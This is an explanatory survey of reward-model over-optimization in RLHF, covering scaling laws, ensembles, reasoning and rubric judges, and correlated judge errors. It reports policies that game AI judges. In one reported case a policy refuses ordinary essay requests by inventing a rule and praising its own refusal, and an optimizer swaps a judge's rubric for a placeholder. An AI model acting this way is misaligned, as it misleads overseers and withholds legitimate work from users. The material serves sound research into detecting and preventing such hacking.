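A reward model that is accurate on average can still mislead training, because training favors the outputs that score highest. An output can score highest because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. The third premise, that the reward model stays accurate on the outputs training selects, is therefore doubtful even when the labels cover every kind of output.

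### How selection favors overrated outputs

Suppose two summaries are equally good, but the reward model's score for each is off by a random amount. Best-of-2 then picks the one the model overrates more. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

Let V be an output's gold reward, X the reward model's error, and U = V + X the proxy reward. Suppose V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward model is as likely to underrate a random output as to overrate it. But if the developer draws many outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, the reward model overrates that output on average, and by more as the number of outputs grows. With 100 outputs, the highest proxy reward averages about 3.5, and half of that, about 1.8, is error. With 10,000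 outputs, it averages about 5.4, and the error is about 2.7.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for this case. When both averages are 0,

expected gold reward = U × Var(V) / [Var(V) + Var(X)].

With equal variances, half of any high score is error. If the error's variance were only 0.25, a fifth would be.

In this example, the gold reward is lower than the score indicates, but it never falls. In over-optimization it does fall, and this requires a different kind of error. The reward model must either make occasional enormous mistakes or make mistakes that depend on features that training can push to extremes. Answer length is one such feature, since a reward model may keep rewarding longer answers well past the point where the added length helps.

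### Rare but enormous errors

Suppose instead that the error exceeds t with probability 1/t², for any t above 1. One output in 100 has an error above 10, and one in 10,000 has an error above 100. Among 10,000 outputs, the best gold reward is about 4, so the selected output is nearly always the one with the largest error, and its gold reward is close to that of a random output. The average gold reward of the selected output rises from 0 with a single draw to about 0.3 with 100 draws, then falls to about 0.03 with 10,000.

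The difference lies in the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly very large values become rare. The probability of a light-tailed error, such as a normally distributed one, falls at least exponentially with its size, while that of a heavy-tailed error falls more slowly. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty offers little protection against heavy-tailed errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

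In this example, the starting policy produces an output with an error above 10,000 once in 100 million draws. Suppose training raises this to once in 1,000 and changes nothing else. The average proxy reward rises by about 20, because errors above 10,000 average 20,000. The KL divergence is only about 0.01 nats, far less than the 0.19 nats of best-of-2. Yet 999 in 1,000 outputs are as good as before, and the remaining one is no better than a random output. A policy could gain any amount of proxy reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero by choosing rarer and larger errors.

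With light-tailed errors, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the gold reward are independent and light-tailed, and the gold reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the gold reward without limit. In the example with normal distributions, the best policy under a KL penalty has a gold reward equal to the square root of its KL divergence, and a proxy reward twice as high.

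To find out which case applies in practice, the researchers examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normal, but its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate and found none worth exploiting. The best scored about 1.9 above average, but the Llama model was so unlikely to write it that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 nats from the Llama model and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

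This suggests that heavy tails were not a serious problem for those reward models, although light-tailed scores don't prove that the errors were light-tailed. The independence assumption is more doubtful. For instance, an error that grows with length depends on the same features as the gold reward, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence seems to fail in practice.

### Measuring the rise and fall

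In the 2020 summary experiments, human preference rose and then fell as optimization increased, but tracing the curve precisely would have taken many human labels. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which served as the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, always preferring the output it scored higher. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each. Because a model computed the gold reward, they could measure it at every stage.

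They found that the gold reward followed simple formulas in d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β ln d).

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy reward model and the optimization method. (This β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient.) Roughly, α describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimization then lowers it.

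Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25. These are invented values, but they show how best-of-n behaves:

| d | KL divergence (nats) | Outputs drawn (n) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

The gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), which is 2 here, and falls back to its starting level at d = 4. A developer who drew 22,000 outputs would get no higher a gold reward than one who drew six, but a much higher proxy reward.

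With the same coefficients, the reinforcement learning formula peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), or about 20, which corresponds to a KL divergence of roughly 400 nats. Real coefficients differ between the methods, but Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to over-optimize it. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how much two methods have optimized. When the researchers compared the methods at equal proxy reward, the curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

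The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and its predictions then matched new results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula is less satisfactory near the start of optimization, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

The curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are more erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy reward out of 10 was "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. The highest out of 100 was an answer about tornadoes. Its proxy reward was almost four times as high, but its gold reward was −0.34.

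### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models allowed more optimization before the gold reward fell. For reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same at every size, while β fell steadily as the proxy grew. In the best-of-n example, halving β to 0.125 would double the peak gold reward and move the peak from 4 nats to 16.

More labels also helped, though the pattern was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size predicted labels little better than chance. There was weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out labels are equally robust to optimization, whether that loss results from model size or the amount of data. This would make held-out tests more useful, but the proxies in these experiments were all trained on the same kind of data, which made their losses easier to compare.

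Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters seemed about equally good at finding a reward model's mistakes. Their gold rewards peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards was almost the same for both. The larger policy gained less from training because it was better to begin with. The researchers compared only these two sizes, and they caution that much more capable policies might manipulate a reward model deliberately, which could break these trends.

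Gao and colleagues found that, at a given KL divergence, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward. The penalty only made training settle closer to the initial policy, as stopping early would have done. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

They also worked out what their formula implies if a developer periodically retrains the reward model on fresh labels. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k, and α and β stay the same in every round, the total gold reward is

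d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

Retraining over k rounds therefore adds βd ln k to the gold reward. With β = 0.25 and d = 20, four rounds would raise a gold reward of 5.0 by about 6.9. This estimate is probably optimistic, since the researchers did not test either assumption, and the formula must fail when the rounds become very short.

### What a simulated gold reward cannot test

The gold reward model is an imperfect model of human judgment. For the riddle about holes and water, it scored an answer about potholes at 0.55, higher than the correct answer, "A sponge". A policy that satisfied it perfectly would inherit such mistakes, and the experiment would count them as successes. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation. Their curves measure the gap between the proxy and the gold model's labels, but not the gap between those labels and what people want.

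The proxy and gold models also had the same architecture, so they probably shared some errors. The experiment could not have detected any flaw that both models rewarded, and the true decline might begin earlier than the curves show. The labels also contained no random errors.

### The same curve without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that direct preference optimization (DPO) over-optimizes even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models of three sizes on the Reddit summary comparisons, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven settings for how far the policy could move. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

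For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. When the policy was allowed to diverge further, it often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula and a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula, both fit the win rates well and about equally so, so these results don't show which is better. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, began to over-optimize almost immediately. IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected outputs instead of an ever wider one, over-optimized the least.

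Errors grow because the comparisons don't determine how much probability the policy gives to answers that labelers never compared. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and labelers have compared only A and B, preferring each once. The DPO loss is lowest when training leaves the ratio of A's probability to B's unchanged. If the policy started out giving A and B equally often, it can reach that minimum by giving each half the time, or by almost always giving C, which no labeler has judged, and giving A and B equally rarely. In a small simulated task, Rafailov and colleagues confirmed that all three methods shifted probability to sequences absent from the comparisons.

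Among DPO and SLiC policies, the implicit reward's accuracy on comparisons had almost no relationship to the quality of the summaries, so this usual check gave little warning of the problem. Correcting for length did not remove the problem, so the policies exploited other features too.

### Stopping in time

The simplest response is to stop optimizing at the peak, but finding the peak requires gold judgments of the current policy's outputs, because the coefficients vary between reward models. A developer who guesses too low a limit on KL divergence gives up real improvement.

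*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) uses a few gold judgments to set the limit. After training, the method combines several models to choose outputs, and adjusts each model's weight in the combination to maximize the gold reward on a small calibration sample. For math problems, known answers can replace gold scores. With a small sample, though, the chosen weights may score well by luck, which is the winner's curse again on a smaller scale.

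### Ensembles and pessimistic scoring

Another response is to train several reward models and distrust outputs they disagree on. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of combining the models' scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets the penalty for disagreement.

Suppose five reward models score one summary 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all five give a second summary 1.5. The first has the higher mean, 2 against 1.5, because of the single 6. But its lowest score is 1, and its variance is 4, so with λ = 0.5 its penalized score is 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0. The second summary's lowest score and penalized score are both 1.5, so it ranks higher under either of the two cautious rules.

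The researchers followed Gao and colleagues' design, using open models and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model trained on human preferences. In some runs, they also reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between labelers. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 outputs, ensembles of five small reward models raised the final gold reward over that of a typical single model by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. The researchers found no over-optimization with the two cautious rules, but they did find it with the mean when the labels were noisy.

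In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules alone only delayed over-optimization, but adding a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01) prevented it. With a single reward model, preventing it required a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward. Four or five reward models worked better than three, and the difference between four and five was usually small.

Running several reward models multiplies the compute needed for scoring. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduced that compute by giving one network three scoring heads. Training against a single reward model again made the gold reward rise and then fall, and using the network with three heads made the fall smaller.

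Pessimism can also reject good outputs that are merely unfamiliar. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes guarding against regret, the reward lost by not choosing the best output, instead of low reward alone. Suppose answer A is certain to be worth 1, while answer B is worth either 0.9 or 5. A rule based only on the worst case chooses A. But choosing A could lose 4 points, while choosing B could lose at most 0.1, so a rule that minimizes the largest possible regret chooses B. Both rules still depend on considering the right possible rewards.

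### Errors that every reward model shares

Disagreement between reward models can reveal only the errors they don't share. In the first example, the error had a variance of 1, and the best of 100 had a gold reward of 1.8. If five reward models made independent errors of that size, averaging their scores would raise the gold reward to 2.3. If half of the error variance is common to all five, averaging raises it only to 2.0, and adding more models can't raise it above about 2.05.

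Coste and colleagues trained their reward models from the same pretrained network on the same labels, varying only the starting weights of the scoring head and the order of the training data. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tried to make their reward models more varied. They pretrained five versions of T5, an open language model, from scratch at each of three sizes, and fine-tuned each version five times on human preference data.

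All 25 reward models for a given task and size were about equally accurate on held-out labels. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement. Models that shared a pretraining run agreed more, and they tended to overrate the same outputs.

Training on comparisons leaves an arbitrary offset in each reward model's scores for a prompt, so the lowest of several models' scores may simply come from the model with the lowest offset. To combine the models, the researchers therefore added a small penalty during training that kept each pair's scores centered near zero.

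In best-of-n selection of Reddit summaries, those chosen by a single reward model of the largest size beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time on average. The win rate rose to 87.3% with an ensemble of reward models that shared one pretraining run, and to 90% with an ensemble drawn from five separate pretraining runs. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. When the researchers used a prompted PaLM 2 model as the judge instead, they found the same ranking of methods but more over-optimization in reinforcement learning.

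Even the most varied ensembles rewarded some of the same flaws. In the helpfulness data, lists made up about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which avoided errors but made the summaries less useful. Disagreement within the ensemble didn't reveal these problems because its members had all extended the same pattern to outputs far from the labeled ones.

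*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the weights of several fine-tuned reward models into a single model that takes no more compute to run than any one of them. This works because networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model remain similar enough to average. The method therefore can't combine models from different pretraining runs, which helped Eisenstein and colleagues most. *UMM-RM* (2025), which merges specialized parts of a reward model, also notes that single reward models can inherit systematic biases.

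Some newer methods look for signs of exploitation in the policy instead. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy's internal activations differed markedly between over-optimized and normal responses, so the paper proposes giving the reward model access to those activations. The comparison used small groups of responses that researchers had already sorted, and recognizing an unfamiliar exploit may be harder.

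Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the idea that true quality usually changes gradually. If a trivial change to an answer makes its score jump, the score is probably wrong. They therefore penalize the policy when small changes to its weights would change the proxy reward sharply:

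objective = average proxy reward − γ × (size of its gradient)².

The gradient measures how fast the average reward changes as the weights change, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. In a test on grade-school math with a language model as the judge, the gradient grew just as the policy began to exploit the judge's errors and true accuracy collapsed. Training with the penalty avoided the collapse. The researchers report better results with this penalty than with a KL penalty across their experiments.

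Their theoretical argument assumes that outputs vary continuously, but text does not. They also say they have not shown whether the method avoids regions where the reward is flat but wrong. A bonus that a reward model gives to every list could be such an error, because small changes to a list would not remove the bonus.

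## What policies learn when an AI judge sets the reward

Most of the reward models in these over-optimization experiments output a score without written reasoning. A judge that reasons in words before scoring might resist over-optimization better. A prompted judge keeps general knowledge that fine-tuning on labels can erode, so it may recognize faults that no labeled output contained. It follows stated criteria, so it shouldn't reward length unless the instructions ask for it. It also does far more computation per verdict, which it can use to check a claim instead of relying on how the answer sounds.

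There are also reasons to expect the same decline. A training run may need a million verdicts from a judge whose weights and instructions never change, which gives the policy many chances to find the judge's errors. Because the judge is a language model, the text it grades can also influence its verdict, for example by claiming to be correct. And if the judge and the policy learned from similar data, the judge may overlook the mistakes the policy tends to make.

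### Reasoning judges in a training run

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from Meta and Yale, compared reasoning and non-reasoning judges. Like Gao and colleagues, the researchers used a model as the gold standard. This gold judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, reasoned at length before rating each answer from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller judges from the Qwen3 family on about 164,000 of its ratings. The non-reasoning judges learned to output the rating directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded ratings close to the gold judge's. The researchers used these judges to train three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters on about 117,000 other prompts.

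With non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually earned the highest possible rating from the judge that trained them, while their gold ratings fell. Larger judges raised the peak gold rating and delayed its fall, but neither a KL penalty nor even a 14-billion-parameter judge prevented the fall. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold ratings kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

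A Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge learned to refuse ordinary requests, such as one for a 350-word essay on the habits of successful people. It wrote that a rule forbade the request, made up the rule's text, and added an assessment approving of the refusal. The researchers found this pattern consistently across the 100 outputs they inspected. The gold judge treated the invented rule as real and gave the refusal a 9. The judge's instructions already included safeguards against similar tricks seen in earlier runs, and rewriting them to target this one did not help.

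Another judge also rated the outputs highly. On Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline's, the policy scored 90% in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85%, but only 39% on hard prompts. A Llama policy trained with a reasoning judge that compares pairs of answers scored 91% in creative writing and 86% on hard prompts, almost the same as OpenAI's o3, again by manipulating the judge. The two Qwen policies from the main experiment scored lower. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b come from the same developer, so they may share weaknesses that another company's judge would not have.

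The judges' agreement with the gold judge on held-out answers, measured by Krippendorff's α, did not predict these results:

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' gold ratings late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 0.90 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, imitated the gold judge | 0.86 | Rose |
| 8B, reasoning, imitated the gold judge | 0.89 | Rose |
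| 4B, reasoning, did not imitate | 0.85 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, did not imitate | 0.86 | Fell |

Gold ratings rose only when the judge had been trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, so reasoning alone was not enough. Liu and colleagues conclude that a judge benefits from learning the gold judge's reasoning as well as its verdicts. Another possible explanation is that a judge trained on this reasoning also picks up the gold judge's blind spots, so the same outputs fool both. That would explain why gold ratings kept rising after the answers had become useless.

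Longer reasoning by the training judge also led to better policies by the gold judge's standard. Policies trained with an 8-billion-parameter judge declined more severely when it reasoned for about 43 tokens than when it used 200, and they did best when it used almost 1,000. Running the reasoning judges took as many processors as training the policies.

### Where rubric scores and quality part

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI tested whether a rubric leaves less room for such tricks by making the judge check specific criteria. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The training judge was either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b. A panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) regraded the answers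 with the same rubrics.

Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so most of the new credit late in training was undeserved. With gpt-oss-120b, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, such as accepting half of a two-part criterion or giving credit for a point that the answer only implied, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many.

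A better judge can't make up for qualities the checklist leaves out. In the medical run with gpt-oss-120b, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it graded with the checklists. When the same panel compared overall quality without the checklists, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

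The checklists gave 90% of their weight to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% to being correct or leaving something out. It is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong. The trained model's answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues present the link between the weighting and these changes as a correlation. They ran each setting only once, and no people compared the answers. Doctors might mind the extra length less than the panel did, but they presumably wouldn't mind the errors any less.

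Gunjal and colleagues used HealthBench to show that rubric rewards improve medical answers. HealthBench has a milder form of the same imbalance, with 76% of its weight on whether answers include particular content. A higher score may therefore partly reflect longer, more complete answers rather than better ones overall.

Some researchers have tried changing the rubrics. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the policy is optimized against a changing checklist. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubrics and repairs them before training starts. Dropping criteria may make it harder to exploit any one of them, but it can't add a missing penalty for false claims. Repairing the rubric could add that penalty if someone anticipates the problem.

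It also helps to know when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the checklist in view, then measured how probable those answers were under the same policy without the checklist. In every run, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the training judge's score kept rising until the end or close to it. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a judge to see when a policy starts to exploit them and to test tools meant to detect this from training logs.

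### Mistakes that judge and policy share

A judge that grades answers by comparing them with its own accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. Suppose each question has three wrong options and the judge answers 20% of questions incorrectly. If its errors are independent of the policy's, it accepts 0.2 × 1/3, or about 7%, of the policy's wrong answers. If it instead fails on half of the questions the policy gets wrong, and picks the same wrong option in 60% of those failures, it accepts 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, of the policy's wrong answers. On the questions where the two share a mistake, training reinforces the wrong answer and penalizes the right one.

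*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Errors in the answer keys may account for some of this agreement, since two models that both gave the right answer would be marked as making the same mistake.

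Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade the others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. A policy that becomes more accurate than such a judge therefore gets no reward for correct answers to questions the judge gets wrong.

Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are usually right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this with a measure called CAPA. It has the same form as Cohen's κ, but it calculates agreement from the probabilities the models give each option, and defines chance agreement as how often two independent models with the same accuracies as the pair being compared would agree. Two independent models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on 0.8² + 0.2²/3,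 or 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, their CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.42.

Goel and colleagues had nine AI judges mark written answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. Across 130 models, the more capable ones also made more similar mistakes, which suggests that independent judges will become harder to find. However, the study measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, and it did not show that similarity causes the higher scores.

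Using several judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. A standard formula for the number of independent judges that would provide as much information is

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ],

where n is the number of judges and ρ the correlation. With n = 10 and ρ = 0.21, it gives 3.5, matching the paper's estimate. With that correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than 1/0.21, or about 4.8. Choosing a different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model, a cheaper and faster kind of judge. Some of these may not be errors by the judges, since the human raters also disagreed.

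### When a model revises its work on a judge's advice

A judge's feedback can also do harm without any training. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had a model do one round of revision on its 1,080 responses to IFEval, a set of prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. Before revising, the model met 84% of the requirements. Feedback from a judge that was given only the response lowered this to 70%, while telling the model to revise without any feedback raised it to 87%. Revising with the judge's feedback fixed 90 failures but caused 331 new ones.

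On 300 of the responses, repeated feedback lowered the share of requirements met from 85% to 73%, 71% and then 68% over three rounds. Feedback from a judge that saw the full instructions raised the share, mostly in the first round. In another test on the same 300 responses, the judge saw the user's request but not the requirements on format and length, and its feedback still lowered the share by 8 points. This could realistically happen in training, where a judge may see the user's message but not the developer's instructions to the model.

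Even a fully informed judge did not always help. On arithmetic problems, feedback from a Gemini judge that had seen the problem lowered the share of correct solutions from 88% to 86%, though the difference was within the margin of error. Feedback from Claude Haiku 4.5 raised it by about 6 percentage points. Kumar and colleagues wrote down their predictions in advance, but only 32 of the 81 they tested met the standard they had set, so their measurements are more convincing than their theory.

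The revising model was trying to follow the judge's advice, not searching for the judge's weaknesses. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes loops that do search for weaknesses, in which one model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions and keeps whichever version scores best. In one prototype, the model being improved was a judge of code quality. The optimizer replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder, and the judge stopped giving ratings. The evaluation software then filled in a 3 out of 5 for everything. By chance, this was closer to the reference ratings than the judge's own scores, lowering the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system adopted the placeholder.

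Wahi argues that such loops exploit errors in the evaluation instead of averaging them out. Six rounds of rewriting the judge's rubric brought only limited gains in agreement with the reference ratings. The evidence is limited because the test sets had 9 to 100 cases and each pass rate came from a single run. For code quality, a model supplied the reference ratings for 39 of the 54 directories.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

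OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward that amplified a quirk in released models. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. They rose further with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced the mentions to a reward for following "Nerdy", a playful personality that users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

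To find the cause, OpenAI compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that contained neither word. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs with either word higher. OpenAI doesn't say whether an AI judge or a scalar reward model produced this score.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but goblin mentions increased by nearly the same proportion without them. Some of the model's outputs then became examples for further fine-tuning, which reinforced the habit. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. By then it had started training GPT-5.5, which mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did outside the Nerdy personality.

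OpenAI took months to find the cause of the goblin mentions, even though the word "goblin" is easy to count. A tendency to flatter, like the one in the GPT-4o update, can't be counted by searching for a single word.

### How reasoning changes the failure

Reasoning judges can change how training fails and make the failure harder to detect. When policies were trained with non-reasoning judges, the gold judge's ratings fell, revealing the failure. Those ratings kept rising when training used the larger reasoning judges that had learned to imitate the gold judge's long reasoning, because the outputs misled the gold judge too. Checking a policy with a second judge is therefore less reliable, especially if that judge helped train the first.

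The failure was obvious once the researchers read the outputs, because they were refusals instead of essays. Problems are harder to spot in the medical answers from models trained on checklists. Any reader would see that the answers had become longer, but it might take a doctor to find the false claims among the true ones.

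## How much improvement a given number of labels can support

A developer with a fixed number of labels needs to know how much they can improve a policy and when to stop optimizing. Gao and colleagues measured how the gold reward rises and then falls as a policy moves away from its starting point, but they found no clean rule for how the number of labels changes that curve. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. With M comparisons and a policy allowed to reach a KL divergence of K from its starting point, the gain in gold reward grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of ln M and K.

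### The model and its proof

The model assumes a large pool of possible responses whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. (This σ is unrelated to the function in the Bradley-Terry formula.) For each prompt, a random fraction p of the pool is relevant. Labelers compare M pairs, which are chosen without knowing the rewards or which responses will be relevant to future prompts.

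The starting policy ignores rewards, so its responses average μ. The trained policy sees all the comparisons and then picks a relevant response. Its gain, Δ, is the amount by which its average gold reward exceeds μ. Aouad and colleagues prove that

Δ ≤ σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit from K follows from a general inequality. For any quantity f and any two probability distributions P and Q,

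average of f under P ≤ KL(P ‖ Q) + ln(average of exp(f) under Q).

Let P describe the trained policy's choices and Q the starting policy's. Let f be t(R − μ), where R is the gold reward of the chosen response and t is any positive number. The starting policy chooses without regard to reward, so under Q the average of exp(t(R − μ)) is at most exp(t²σ²/2), its value for a normal draw. The inequality then becomes tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2, or

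Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

This holds for every t. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

M limits the improvement because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. Rewards are independent, so the labels give no information about the other responses, whose rewards still average μ. Any gain must come from compared responses that are also relevant to the prompt, and on average there are at most 2pM of these. Even if the labels gave their exact rewards, the policy could at best choose the one with the highest reward.

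Let Z be the amount by which the best of these responses exceeds μ, or 0 if none does. Then exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t(R − μ)) over all of them, so its average is at most (1 + 2pM) exp(t²σ²/2). By Jensen's inequality, t times the average of Z is at most the logarithm of that figure. Dividing by t gives

Δ ≤ ln(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2.

This is the earlier expression with ln(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so its smallest value is σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). The proof also covers noisy labels, because it already assumes that the policy has access to the exact reward of every compared response.

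### Diminishing returns

If every response is relevant to every prompt (p = 1), 1,000 comparisons give a ceiling of σ√(2 ln 2,001), or about 3.9σ. A million comparisons give about 5.4σ, so a thousand times as many labels raise the ceiling by only 38%. Doubling the 3.9σ ceiling would take about 8 trillion comparisons. Returns diminish this quickly because the largest of many normal draws grows very slowly with the number of draws.

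The increase is larger when labels carry over less well between prompts. With p = 0.01, a thousand comparisons support an improvement of 2.5σ and a million support 4.5σ, which is 80% more.

A policy can come fairly close to the ceiling. Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which ranks them all. With p = 1 and no limit on K, 1,000 error-free comparisons can rank 44 responses, the best of which averages about 2.2σ above the mean. A million can rank 1,414, and the best averages about 3.3σ above the mean. When labels are noisy, the developer can rank responses by how often they win, and the loss from mistakes shrinks as the number of comparisons grows.

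The formula also suggests how far to optimize. If K is well below ln(pM), the policy can't use all the information in the labels. If K is well above it, the labels can't support further gain, and more optimization risks exploiting the proxy's errors. The researchers therefore advise letting K grow like ln(pM). A thousand times as many labels would justify raising K by about 6.9 nats. In best-of-n, where the KL divergence is close to ln n − 1, this means increasing n roughly in proportion to the number of labels.

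This advice is about growth and doesn't give a developer an exact stopping point, because nobody knows p for a real dataset. The right constant also depends on the method. Reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n, so a limit that suits best-of-n could stop reinforcement learning too early.

The theory explains why gains level off, but not why the gold reward eventually falls. The proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the labels, and optimizing such an estimate harder never lowers the average gold reward. Real reward models are worse estimates, which is why over-optimization can happen.

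### Testing the law with a simulated gold reward

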